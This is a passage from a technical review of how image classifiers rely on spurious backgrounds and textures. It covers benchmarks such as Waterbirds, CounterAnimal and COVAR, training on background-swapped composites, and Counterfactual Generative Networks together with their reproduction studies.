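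Unlike swapped backgrounds, noise can disrupt a network that draws no conclusions from the background's content, so a fall in accuracy under noise does not show that the network treats water as a sign of a ship. Heat maps are not a substitute either, because their overlap with the objects, averaged over many images, was similar for all the networks, even those with widely different RFS.

*How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that recognition declines steadily as the background becomes less related in meaning to the object, using objects on black, white and patternless noise as controls. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) use background removal as a remedy. They split each picture into objects with a segmentation model, then classify the main object alone, with no extra training. Accuracy came close to 100% on Waterbirds and Mixed-Rand.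 This fits the earlier finding that networks misled by backgrounds often recognise the bird well enough on plain grey. The hard part is choosing which object to keep, and one of the two selection rules they tested uses the correct label, which would not be available in practice.

### Real photographs in unusual places

Unlike these tests, which all alter the picture, the one by Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* uses unaltered animal photographs. They collected the photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran one CLIP model on them and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds. For each animal, the "easy" group contains the photographs with the background on which the model was most accurate, and the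 "hard" group those with the background on which it was least accurate. The resulting test, CounterAnimal, covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. For example, accuracy fell from 97.6% for polar bears on snow to 70.9% on grass, and from 87.8% for vultures in the sky to 41.8% in trees.

The model used for the selection lost 30.2 points between the easy and hard groups. Other CLIP models lost between 9.4 and 24.2, so the difficulty is not limited to that model. Networks trained on ImageNet lost between 7.7 and 20.3, and usually less than a CLIP model of the same architecture. Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet networks are more robust to these particular spurious features. Some of that result comes from their selection, though, because they chose backgrounds on which a CLIP model fails. If they had chosen backgrounds on which an ImageNet network fails, CLIP models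 might have appeared more robust.

Low accuracy can also make a model seem less reliant on the background when the drop is measured in percentage points. LLaVA 1.5, a language model that accepts images, had to choose among only 20 labels instead of 1,000. Its accuracy fell 10 points, from 40.1% to 30.1%, which means it lost a quarter of its correct answers. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 version of CLIP fell 15 points, from 85.4% to 70.3%, but lost less than a fifth of its correct answers.

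Unaltered photographs also differ in more than their backgrounds. CounterAnimal compares flamingos in water with flamingos in the sky, but the birds in the sky are flying, so their pose differs too. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to identify which errors come from the background. They sort the patches of a picture into groups, hide one group at a time from CLIP, and record how much worse the picture then matches the label CLIP chose. They count an error as background-driven if the influential patches lie mostly outside the object.

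The CLIP model was wrong on 32.1% of easy photographs and 46.6% of hard ones. Background-driven errors made up 6.2% of the errors in the easy group and 7.3% in the hard group, or about 2.0% and 3.4% of all photographs in each group. By this count, the background explains only about 1.4 of the 14.5 percentage points between the groups' error rates. In most errors, the model mistook an animal for a similar one, such as a jaguar for a cheetah. However, the method may miss part of the background's influence. When a model relies mainly on the animal but scores two species almost equally, the background may still determine which one it predicts.

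### How vision-language models do without further training

CLIP and its successors can classify images "zero-shot", meaning without training on the benchmark. CLIP compares a picture with a short text for each label and picks the closest match. Roder and Schweighofer tested three models this way on Waterbirds, and all three had lower worst-group accuracy than a ResNet-50 after ordinary training (74.9%). Qwen3-VL came closest, but its accuracy dropped significantly without the instruction to ignore the background.

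The 31.5% they measured for a large CLIP model could reflect either reliance on the background or the unclear category "waterbird". Accuracies for each group help to separate the two. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) gives them for an OpenAI version of CLIP:

| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbirds | 90.5% | 99.1% |

This model's accuracy fell by 18.2 points when waterbirds were moved onto land and by 8.6 points when landbirds were moved onto water. It clearly used the background, but its worst-group accuracy was 70.1%, more than double the larger model's. The two tests used different models and may have described the labels differently, so they do not show that CLIP gets worse with size.

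On Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of four dog breeds in six settings, Roder and Schweighofer found the opposite pattern. CLIP's worst-group accuracy was between 79.6% and 92.4% on the six tasks, and on three of them it beat every method trained for the purpose. Qwen3-VL scored between 72.8% and 85.7%. They attribute this to dogs being very common in the pretraining data and to the breeds having no strong link to the backgrounds, whereas waterbirds do. This seems right. A zero-shot model is not trained on the benchmark's training set, so it cannot learn an artificial link between corgis and beaches from it. Its good score on Spawrious is therefore evidence that it can recognize dog breeds, but only weak evidence that it ignores backgrounds.

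Agarwal and colleagues tested 18 CLIP-type models on links between objects and settings that the models could have learned in pretraining. Their benchmark, COVAR, uses an image-editing model to put objects from 33 ImageNet classes into 20 settings each. One CLIP model's accuracy was on average 23.8 points lower than on the original photographs, though some classes lost almost nothing and others more than 50 points. COVAR has no equivalent of Mixed-Same, so part of that loss may be due to the editing. Making the objects smaller cut this model's accuracy further, from 52.2% to 25.0%, and raised the share of its errors driven by the background from 15.6% to 33.9%.

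Larger models did better overall on COVAR because they made fewer errors that weren't caused by the background. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 correctly classified 52.2% of the images with new backgrounds, and its larger ViT-L/14 correctly classified 56.5%. The background caused 15.6% of the smaller model's errors and 17.1% of the larger model's. Given the models' error rates, this amounts to about 7% of all images for both.

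Other evidence on model size is mixed. On CounterAnimal, Wang and colleagues found smaller drops for larger CLIP models and for models trained on carefully filtered data, but no consistent benefit from adding more data. *From What to How* (2025) also found that larger versions of CLIP were better at telling members of a class from images that only share a spurious feature with it. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) tested models with one or several spurious features at once and reached the conclusion in its title. In UrbanCars, a benchmark of car pictures, both the background and an accompanying object can mislead a model, so one that ignores only one of them may still fail.

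*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tests models on questions about pictures instead of fixed lists of labels. It starts from real questions that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, answered wrongly, and uses generated images to check whether a spurious feature caused the error. The resulting benchmark covers 124 kinds of spurious correlation, each with one realistic and ten generated examples. The best of 15 models answered 37.1% correctly. Fine-tuning on generated examples of some correlations raised accuracy to 78.4%, apparently including on kinds that the training examples had not covered. As with CounterAnimal, choosing examples that one model got wrong makes the test harder than everyday use. The models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier.

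## Training on images with swapped backgrounds

The composites used to test whether a classifier relies on backgrounds can also be used to train classifiers. They are the simplest counterfactual images to make because the object and nearly all of the background come from existing photographs.

### Making a composite

Let $x_i$ be the photograph that supplies the object and $x_j$ the one that supplies the background. Their masks $m_i$ and $m_j$ have the value 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The composite is

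$$\tilde{x} = m_i \odot x_i + (1-m_i) \odot g\big((1-m_j) \odot x_j\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $g$ fills the hole where the second photograph's own object used to be. The new image keeps the label $y_i$.

Unless the original object is removed from the background photograph and the gap filled, a composite can show two objects but carry only one label. In training on ImageNet, Nauen, Moser and colleagues (*ForAug*, 2025) got 43.0% accuracy when they pasted objects onto photographs that still contained their original object, and 68.7% when they removed that object first.

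Most methods draw replacement backgrounds from all classes, because a background from another photograph of the same class preserves the link between class and background. Some combinations of object and background are much harder to classify than others. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background. Average accuracy was 50.3% when Li paired them at random and 43.7% on a pairing on which other classifiers had been least accurate. Airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea accounted for most of the drop.

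As on ImageNet-9, pasting itself affected the results. When Li pasted 800 objects back onto their original backgrounds, the number of correct answers changed by more than 8 for 6 of 20 classifiers. Blurring the edge of the mask makes the seam less visible, but it added only 0.1 points when Nauen and colleagues used it in training.

### Keeping the object or keeping the background

Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, trained on two kinds of altered image. Their "factual" image keeps the object and changes its surroundings, which makes it a counterfactual image in the sense used so far. Their "counterfactual" image keeps the background and removes the object, so the old label no longer applies. If $x_{\text{F}}$ and $x_{\text{CF}}$ are the two altered versions of image $x$ with label $y$, the loss is

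$$L = -\log P(y \mid x)\; -\; \log P(y \mid x_{\text{F}})\; -\; \log\big(1 - P(y \mid x_{\text{CF}})\big).$$

The first two terms reward the correct answer on the original and factual images. The third penalises the original label when the object has been removed. If the network gives an image of an empty lake a 90% probability of being a waterbird, the loss from this term is 2.3. At a probability of 10%, the loss is 0.1. Chang and colleagues also tried training the network to give all classes equal probabilities, but this did little to remove the spurious correlation.

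With only two classes, the third term has a side effect. "Not a waterbird" then means "landbird", so the network learns to treat an empty lake as evidence of a landbird instead of ignoring it. The results on Waterbirds fit this:

| Images added to the originals | Waterbirds, usual backgrounds | Waterbirds, unusual backgrounds | ImageNet-9, Mixed-Same | ImageNet-9, Mixed-Rand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
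| None | 98.4% | 76.1% | 71.0% | 51.5% |
| Factual | 98.4% | 80.7% | 73.8% | 57.1% |
| Counterfactual | 95.2% | 85.6% | 68.7% | 53.3% |
| Both | 94.8% | 89.6% | 71.5% | 58.2% |

Counterfactual images raised accuracy on unusual backgrounds by 9.5 points but lowered it by 3.2 points on usual ones. Factual images raised accuracy less on unusual backgrounds but did not lower it on usual ones. The figures for unusual backgrounds combine both minority groups, so worst-group accuracy could be lower. On ImageNet-9, factual images raised accuracy even on matching backgrounds. Chang and colleagues suggest that the extra pictures of each object helped the network learn the objects better.

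CAGAN, an inpainting network, generated these counterfactual images. Filling the hole left by the object with shuffled pixels instead reduced accuracy on Waterbirds images with unusual backgrounds to 71.7%, lower than with ordinary training. This is probably because only the images without an object have a scrambled patch, so the classifier can satisfy the third term by detecting the patch and still rely on the water. The hole's outline can also reveal what was removed, so on ImageNet-9 Chang and colleagues removed a rectangle instead of the object's exact shape.

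### Camera traps and useful backgrounds

Chang and colleagues also tested natural photographs from camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes. Each camera records the same scene repeatedly, so a classifier can learn which animals appear in which scene. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) cites a study of Canadian park cameras in which accuracy fell from 95.6% at training locations to 68.7% at new ones.

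Chang and colleagues trained on 13,553 photographs of 15 classes from the American Southwest. They measured AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random image of a class above a random image from outside it, so guessing gives 50%. At new locations, ordinary training reached 70.2%. Adding both kinds of altered image raised this to 72.3%, but scores varied by one to two points between runs, so the gain may be due to chance. Another method makes no new images and instead penalises the network when its output is sensitive to pixels outside the animal's bounding box. It reached 72.2%. Combining that penalty with counterfactual images gave the best result, 74.0%. The benefit on these natural photographs was much smaller and less certain than on Waterbirds.

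One possible reason is that wild animals' surroundings contain useful information. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) note that an elephant is very unlikely to appear in a Guatemalan forest, and that the habitat helps identify an animal that is blurred or half hidden. They pasted animals only onto backgrounds from cameras that had also recorded the same species, which varies details such as the number of trees but roughly preserves the habitat. On a dataset with 243 training cameras, the method scored 36.5% at new locations, compared with 33.3% for the best alternative. They also analysed a simplified linear model, in which error in new places was high both when every background feature was randomised and when the spurious ones were left unchanged.

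### AutoBackSwap

Chang and colleagues' method needs a mask or bounding box for every training image. AutoBackSwap, from Roder and Schweighofer, learns to produce rough masks from a few examples. For Waterbirds, one person labelled 287 images by marking which squares of a 16-by-16 grid contained part of the bird, which took a little over four hours. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Train a small network, the detector, on the labelled images to estimate how likely each square is to contain part of the bird.
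2. Run the detector on the whole training set and make two masks per image. A strict one cuts out the bird with as little old background as possible. A lenient one clears the bird from the background, so that no part of it remains.
3. Fill the holes with AOT-GAN, a pretrained inpainting network. This gives one collection of labelled birds and another of empty backgrounds.
4. At each training step, draw a bird at random, then rotate, resize and shift it. Draw a background independently of the bird and paste the two together.
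5. Update the classifier by ordinary training on these composites, using the birds' labels.

The classifier trains only on images with swapped backgrounds, so backgrounds match labels only by chance from the start. This training also needs no extra loss terms to balance.

Roder and Schweighofer measured 93.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, higher than with the reweighting methods they tried or with Chang and colleagues' method, which reached 85.7% with exact masks. When they removed the minority groups from training, accuracy fell to 92.2%, and to 79.1% for Chang and colleagues' method. Waterbirds test images are also composites, which may favour a classifier trained only on composites.

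#### Doing without background labels

Ideally, step 4 would choose land or water with equal probability and then draw a background of that kind, but this requires someone to label every background. Roder and Schweighofer instead choose one of the two classes with equal probability and take the background from a photograph of that class. Half the composites still have water backgrounds, because the link between class and background is equally strong for both classes. If that link were weak, the class would be a poor substitute for a background label, but there would also be less need to break the link.

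| How the background is drawn | Worst-group accuracy, all groups in training | Worst-group accuracy, no minority groups |
|---|---|---|
| By kind of background | 93.8% | 92.2% |
| By class | 93.0% | 92.2% |
| From all backgrounds equally | 93.1% | 91.7% |

These differences are about as large as the variation between runs. Drawing from all backgrounds equally puts only 26% of the birds on water, because landbird photographs are more common. But waterbirds and landbirds are equally likely to be placed on water, so the background still carries no information about the label. This is true of all three procedures, which differ only in how often each kind of background appears.

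#### Masks and fills

Errors in the masks matter more, and masks that are too small do more harm than masks that are too large. Roder and Schweighofer derived grid labels from the exact outlines of the birds, normally counting a square as bird if the bird covered at least a quarter of it. Counting every square with at least one bird pixel made the masks too large and lowered worst-group accuracy only slightly. Counting only squares entirely filled by the bird made the masks too small and lowered accuracy sharply. Nauen and colleagues saw the same pattern on TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. An oversized mask includes a rim of the old background, while an undersized one can cut off the bill or the feet, which the classifier needs.

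More precise masks help up to a point. Grids of 8 by 8 or coarser did much worse than 16 by 16, while finer grids gave modest gains if there were enough labelled images. On a set of generated vehicle images, worst-group accuracy was 90.1% with exact masks and 87.2% with the detector's masks.

Removing the original object is essential, but the quality of the fill made little difference. Filling the hole with AOT-GAN raised worst-group accuracy by only about two points over scrambled pixels or the image's average colour, although plain grey and random noise did somewhat worse. In Chang and colleagues' results, the fill could determine whether the method helped at all. The results probably differ because AutoBackSwap places the filled hole behind a randomly chosen bird, so an unrealistic patch gives no clue to the label.

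### Finding the object without any masks

In *Decompose-and-Compose*, Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) split each image into two parts without using mask labels. They start with a network trained by ERM and compute an attribution map, which scores each pixel by its influence on the network's prediction. They then hide the lowest-scoring 20% of pixels, then 40%, and so on. The loss changes little at first, then climbs steeply once they start hiding pixels the network relies on. They stop at the bend in the loss curve and treat the remaining pixels as one part and the hidden pixels as the other.

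The next step pairs images with different labels. It uses only images with a low loss, because their maps are more reliable and most of them come from the majority groups. A waterbird on water and a landbird on land then yield a waterbird on land. The average colour of the training batch fills any gaps. As in DFR, only the last layer is retrained, with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{original}} + \alpha L_{\text{combined}},$$

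where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the composites (10 for Waterbirds).

The map shows what the network uses, which may be the object or the spurious feature. Noohdani and colleagues therefore run the method both ways and keep the version with the higher worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels there. The two versions can differ enormously:

| Dataset | Highlighted part treated as the object | Highlighted part treated as the background |
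|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.4% | 22.6% |
| MetaShift | 79.0% | 45.0% |
| CelebA | 84.6% | 83.9% |
| Dominoes | 19.6% | 89.2% |

The Dominoes dataset joins each photograph of a car or truck to a handwritten digit that matches the label 90% of the time, and the network relies mainly on the digit. On Waterbirds, the network relies more on the bird, even though its worst-group accuracy is poor.

With the better choice, worst-group accuracy on the test images rose from 70.8% to 92.3% on Waterbirds, from 61.3% to 78.3% on MetaShift and from 72.8% to 89.2% on Dominoes. It rose from 41.7% to 81.9% on CelebA, but Noohdani and colleagues also balanced the classes when retraining on that dataset, which probably accounts for part of the gain. The method suits CelebA poorly, partly because the maps cover only some of the hair, so both parts of the image contain hair. Some spurious features also belong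 to the hair itself, and stay with it when it is moved to another picture. For example, Noohdani and colleagues found that 46% of blond people in the collection have wavy hair, compared with 29% of the others.

*BackMix* (2025) also mixes objects and backgrounds without mask labels, but for open-set recognition, in which a classifier must detect images that belong to none of its classes.

### Recombining all of ImageNet

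Nauen and colleagues applied recombination to the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet. A segmentation model receives the name of the class and proposes up to three masks per image, and an inpainting model fills the hole left by removing each masked area. The choice of mask depends partly on six existing classifiers, with preference given to a mask if they can identify the class from the cut-out but not from the filled background. At the reported speed, this processing takes about 240 hours on one graphics chip, but it is needed only once. During training, each object gets a random background, position and size, and the training steps take only about 1% longer.

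Training on images with swapped backgrounds raised one mid-sized vision transformer's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 69.5% to 75.5% when used with basic augmentation. Accuracy stayed at 81.9% when the strongest standard augmentations were already in use. ResNet-50 gained half a percentage point.

Much of the improvement in average accuracy seems to come from changes other than breaking the link between class and background. A smaller transformer scored 79.1% with ordinary training, 80.7% with backgrounds from the same class and 81.4% with backgrounds from any class. Same-class backgrounds preserve the link, so about two-thirds of the gain came from other changes, such as the variety of positions and sizes.

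Here, training the smaller transformer on composites alone, as AutoBackSwap does, gave only 68.7% accuracy, ten points below ordinary training. Mixing in the original images raised this to 81.2%. Accuracy also depended on when the originals were used. On TinyImageNet, it was 72.9% without originals, 73.2% when their share shrank during training and 74.9% when it grew. Ending on originals presumably helps because the test images are also unedited, but it brings back the usual backgrounds.

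Even so, reliance on backgrounds fell. In one test, moving pasted objects from their own backgrounds to random ones lowered the mid-sized transformer's accuracy by 18.4 points after ordinary training and by 10.0 points after recombination. Recombination also raised its accuracy on both kinds of background. On CounterAnimal's unaltered animal photographs, the gap in transformers' accuracy between common and uncommon backgrounds narrowed too, mainly because accuracy on the uncommon ones improved.

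## Generators with separate controls for shape, texture and background

Pasting an object onto a new scene leaves the object's texture unchanged, so it will not correct a classifier that recognises elephants by their grey, wrinkled skin and makes little use of their outline. Varying the texture requires redrawing the image.

### Repainting ImageNet

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues measured how heavily standard networks rely on texture in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). They used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface appearance of another, to make 1,280 images with conflicting shape and texture, such as a cat with elephant skin. They defined *shape bias* as the share of answers that matched the shape, out of all answers that matched either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

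Stylized-ImageNet consists of every ImageNet photograph repainted in the style of a randomly selected painting, so that local texture no longer indicates the class. This was checked by training a network that can only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The correct class was among its top five answers for 70.0% of pictures in ordinary ImageNet and 10.0% in the repainted version.

Training a ResNet-50 on the repainted images alone raised its shape bias to 81% but cut its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both repainted images and ordinary photographs gave 74.6% accuracy on the latter, and a final round on ordinary photographs raised this to 76.7%, slightly above the original 76.1%. But repainting changes the whole picture, including the background. Sauer and Geiger object that it doesn't let researchers choose which factor the classifier should learn to ignore.

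### Why an ordinary generator repeats the combinations it has seen

A generator with one control for each factor would give that choice. Training a standard image generator on the biased photographs and then adjusting its inputs may not produce the missing combinations, because training pushes the generator to match the data, including its gaps. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), for example, one network turns random numbers into images while a second learns to distinguish them from real ones, and the first is trained to make its images harder to distinguish. If every zero in the training data is red, a generator that matches the data perfectly never draws a green zero.

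Sauer and Geiger tried this with a variational autoencoder, a generator that compresses each picture into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. They used a version meant to give each factor its own number, and trained it on digits whose colour depended on the digit. Changing one number altered colour and shape together, and adding more numbers did not help, because nothing in the data distinguished "red" from "zero".

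Diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture step by step, have the same trouble even when they receive a separate label for each attribute. *CoInD* (2025) found that models trained without some combinations of attributes struggled to produce them on request and reproduced the dependencies in their training data. In *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025), a model trained without pictures of blond women sometimes gave them beards. Both papers attribute the problem to the training objective, which rewards a model for making its training pictures more probable but not for treating the attributes as independent. They propose adding that independence as a training requirement.

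### The Counterfactual Generative Network

Sauer and Geiger built the separation into the generator's structure. Their Counterfactual Generative Network (CGN) has three networks, which they call mechanisms. One draws a mask $m$ that gives the object's shape, one fills the whole frame with the object's texture $f$, and one draws a background $b$ without the object. A fixed rule combines them:

$$x = m \odot f + (1-m) \odot b.$$

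This is the rule for pasting a cut-out onto a new scene, except that networks now draw all three parts.

For ImageNet, each mechanism starts as a copy of BigGAN, a pretrained generator that takes random noise $u$ and a class label $y$ and draws a picture of that class. The copies all draw complete pictures at first, so training has to turn them into specialists. At each step, the three mechanisms and an unmodified BigGAN receive the same noise and label, and the combined picture has to resemble BigGAN's. This stage uses no real photographs. The total loss is

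$$L = L_{\text{rec}} + L_{\text{shape}} + \lambda_{t} L_{\text{text}} + \lambda_{b} L_{\text{bg}},$$

where $\lambda_t$ and $\lambda_b$ set the weight of the last two terms.

The reconstruction loss $L_{\text{rec}}$ compares the combined picture with BigGAN's, both pixel by pixel and through the internal features of another pretrained network.

The shape loss acts on the mask. The shape mechanism draws a picture, and U2-Net, a network pretrained to find the most eye-catching object in a scene, extracts a mask from it. One part of the loss pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1. The other keeps the mask's average value $\mu$ between 10% and 90% of the frame:

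$$\max(0,\ \tau-\mu) + \max\big(0,\ \mu-(1-\tau)\big), \qquad \tau = 0.1.$$

(The published formula has $\tau$ where $1-\tau$ stands here. That would push every mask towards covering exactly 10% of the frame, so it is presumably a misprint.)

For the texture loss, the program cuts 36 small patches from the part of the combined picture where the mask is strongest, arranges them in a 6-by-6 grid and enlarges the grid to full size. The texture mechanism's output has to resemble this grid, which shows the object's surface but not its outline. The patches are large enough to preserve local details such as an eye.

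The background loss penalises the background mechanism whenever U2-Net still finds a prominent object in the mechanism's output. During training, the object shrinks and then disappears, and the mechanism fills the space with plausible scenery.

#### What happens when a loss is missing

In one test, Sauer and Geiger removed one loss at a time. Bagad, Hilders and colleagues (2022) repeated it in *[Re] Reproducibility Study of "Counterfactual Generative Networks"*. Unmodified BigGAN had an inception score of 202.9, an automatic rating of how recognisable and varied the pictures are.

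| Loss removed | Inception score, Sauer and Geiger | Average mask value, Sauer and Geiger | Inception score, Bagad and colleagues | Average mask value, Bagad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 130.2 | 0.3 | 156.1 | 0.3 |
| Shape | 85.9 | 0.2 | 100.8 | 0.3 |
| Texture | 198.4 | 0.9 | 186.5 | 0.4 |
| Background | 195.6 | 0.1 | 200.9 | 0.1 |
| Reconstruction | 38.4 | 0.3 | 19.3 | 0.4 |

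Without the background loss, the mask shrinks to almost nothing and the background mechanism draws the entire picture, object included. The result looks good because it is almost what BigGAN would have drawn, but the factors are no longer separate, so a high score can be a sign of failure. In Sauer and Geiger's test, removing the texture loss caused the opposite collapse, with the texture mechanism drawing nearly everything. Bagad and colleagues did not see that collapse. Their masks stayed at a normal size, but the textures still contained pieces of background. The texture loss therefore seems necessary, although one could not have told this from either number in the table for their run.

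Removing the shape loss gives blurred masks that mix texture and background. Without the reconstruction loss, each mechanism can satisfy its own loss regardless of how the combined image looks.

#### Mixing the labels

After training, each mechanism can receive a different label. With 1,000 classes and three mechanisms, there are a billion possible combinations, such as a triumphal arch with elephant skin in front of a viaduct. The images are generated from noise, and no step recovers the noise that would reproduce a real photograph, so strictly speaking each image is a counterfactual version of another generated image rather than of a real photograph.

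The separation is imperfect. For a small bird high in the sky, the texture still contains a lot of sky. Large objects can leave traces in the background, such as a dog's snout, though the new object usually covers them. Bagad and colleagues also saw poor results for crowded scenes and for complicated textures such as crossword puzzles.

### One classifier head per factor

For digits, Sauer and Geiger trained an ordinary classifier to predict the label given to the shape mechanism. For ImageNet, they used a ResNet-50 with three output layers, or heads, on top of shared features. If a generated picture has the shape of an ostrich, the texture of a strawberry and a diving scene as background, the shape head is trained to predict "ostrich", the texture head "strawberry" and the background head the class of the diving scene. Because the labels vary independently, no head can improve by using another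 head's factor. Half of each training batch consists of real photographs, for which the classifier averages the three heads' outputs.

The averaged answer is also the classifier's final prediction, so texture and background still influence it. When Bagad and colleagues examined generated pictures, the shape head was often right, but the other two heads made the averaged answer wrong.

### Results on digits

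Sauer and Geiger used three sets of handwritten digits in their tests. In coloured MNIST, the ink colour indicates the digit in every training image. Double-coloured MNIST adds a background colour that also indicates the digit, and Wildlife MNIST replaces the colours with striped and veined textures. In the test images, only the shape indicates the digit, and random guessing would give 10% accuracy.

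| Method | Coloured | Double-coloured | Wildlife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| Adding images from an ordinary GAN | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| Learning Not to Learn | 81.8% | 69.9% | 11.5% |
| Invariant risk minimisation, best version | 59.8% | 78.9% | 76.8% |
| Adding CGN images | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |

Learning Not to Learn penalises internal features that reveal the spurious feature. Invariant risk minimisation compares several training sets to find features whose link with the label is the same in all of them. Its training data therefore included some digits that broke the usual link between the spurious feature and the label, up to 10% in one of the sets. The CGN's training data had no such digits, so reweighting would have had no minority images to work with.

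Sauer and Geiger's design supplied information that the data lacked. They decided in advance that an image consists of a shape, a texture and a background, and that the shape determines the label. The digits fit this description exactly.

They also tried dropping the assumption about which factor matters. They trained three classifiers on generated double-coloured digits, one for each factor, and tested them on sets in which the colours agreed with the digit 90%, 95% or 100% of the time. The shape classifier's accuracy stayed at about 85%. As the link between colour and digit grew stronger, the background classifier's accuracy rose from 82.5% to 90.2% and the ink-colour classifier's from 58.7% to 65.1%. A factor whose usefulness varies between sets is probably spurious, but detecting this requires sets in which the strength of the link differs.

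### Results on ImageNet

On ImageNet, the three heads responded to different features, as intended:

| Training images | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 21.4% | 76.1% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 81.4% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet | 34.7% | 74.6% |
| ImageNet and CGN images, shape head | 54.8% | 74.0% (three heads averaged) |
| ImageNet and CGN images, texture head | 16.7% | as above |
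| ImageNet and CGN images, background head | 22.9% | as above |

The shape head has a much higher shape bias than a network trained on both ordinary and repainted photographs. Average accuracy is 2.1 points lower than with ordinary training. Sauer and Geiger acknowledge that their pictures are not good enough to improve ImageNet accuracy, and note that pictures from better generators weren't either at the time.

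They also measured the background gap, the difference in accuracy between class-typical and random backgrounds:

| Training images | Unaltered photographs | Matching backgrounds | Random backgrounds | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 95.6% | 86.2% | 78.9% | 7.3 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 89.2% | 73.1% | 63.7% | 9.4 |
| ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet | 94.7% | 85.9% | 78.5% | 7.4 |
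| ImageNet and CGN images | 94.2% | 83.4% | 80.1% | 3.3 |

Adding CGN images cut the gap in accuracy between matching and random backgrounds by 4.0 points, more than half its size, but most of that came from a 2.8-point drop in accuracy on matching backgrounds. Some drop is expected when a classifier relies less on a helpful clue. Accuracy on random backgrounds rose by only 1.2 points, reducing the error rate from 21.1% to 19.9%.

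Even that improvement is uncertain, because an ordinary ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scored 76.3% on random backgrounds in Xiao and colleagues' test and 78.9% in Sauer and Geiger's. That 2.6-point difference is more than twice the gain from CGN images. Repainted images did not narrow the gap, which fits the criticism that they do not target the background.

Sauer and Geiger attribute part of the remaining gap to differences between generated and real images. If these figures come from the averaged prediction, the background head may also contribute to the gap, since it is trained to rely on backgrounds.

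### What two teams could reproduce

Two teams at the University of Amsterdam tried to reproduce these results in 2022. Besides Bagad and colleagues, there were Ankit, Ambekar and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Counterfactual Generative Networks*. Both could use generators that Sauer and Geiger had already trained and released. The digit results were as follows:

| Generator and classifier training data | Coloured | Double-coloured | Wildlife |
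|---|---|---|---|
| Sauer and Geiger | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| Bagad and colleagues: released generator, with original images | 95.9% | 85.5% | 62.8% |
| Bagad and colleagues: released generator, CGN images only | 92.3% | 86.5% | 81.4% |
| Ankit and colleagues: released generator, with original images | 97.0% | 92.3% | 88.4% |
| Ankit and colleagues: retrained generator, with original images | 69.0% | 88.5% | 72.9% |

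With the released generators, most results came close to those originally reported. Bagad and colleagues noticed that the paper describes training on both original and generated images, while the released code uses only generated ones. Adding the original images made little difference except on Wildlife MNIST, where it lowered their score by almost 19 points. Ankit and colleagues saw a small gain from the same addition, so the cause of the drop is unclear. Bagad and colleagues ran most experiments only once.

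Training a new generator was much less reliable. When Bagad and colleagues tried it, some digit masks turned into a black disc with a white border and stayed that way. They mostly fixed this by penalising mask pixels near the edge of the picture, which brought average accuracy on coloured digits to 89.8%. Ankit and colleagues instead added a loss that rewards structural similarity. It helped on Wildlife MNIST but lowered accuracy on coloured digits from 61.1% to 44.8%.

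The reported training time was also hard to match. Sauer and Geiger report that the ImageNet generator trains in 12 hours on one graphics card. Both teams estimated about 200 hours with the default settings, although Bagad and colleagues later found another settings file that reduced this to about 20 hours.

Neither team had the resources to train classifiers on all of ImageNet, so they used a subset with about 35,000 training images. Bagad and colleagues again found a higher shape bias in the shape head (49.1%) than in the texture head (20.5%). They measured a background gap of 4.9 points and took this as support for the original trend. But their classifier scored 73.2% on matching backgrounds and 68.3% on random ones, both far below the 86.2% and 78.9% of the ordinary network in the original paper. Its narrower gap therefore doesn't show that it performs better on unusual backgrounds.

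Their classifier also did worse than an ordinary ResNet-50 on three other sets of difficult images, including sketches, where it scored 11.8% against 24.1%. This is surprising for a method meant to emphasise shape. The small training set may be the cause, because fine-tuning on it also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 75.6% to 56.8%, but they did not fine-tune a network on the same photographs without CGN images to check.

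Ankit and colleagues found no gain in shape bias, with 47.0% for the shape head and 48.1% for ordinary training. The second figure is more than twice the 21.4% in the original paper, which suggests that something else in the set-up differed. Their classifier's accuracy on new ImageNet photographs was 11.4% when trained with CGN images and 73.1% when trained without them. Their scores on matching and random backgrounds were close to chance, so the gap between the two is uninformative. The ImageNet gains remain unconfirmed at full scale, although the digit results have independent support.

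### Where three factors are not enough

Sauer and Geiger name two main limits of their approach. It assumes that someone knows the causal structure in advance, and that each picture has one main object against a distinct background. Medical images often have no such division, and neither do scenes with several objects.

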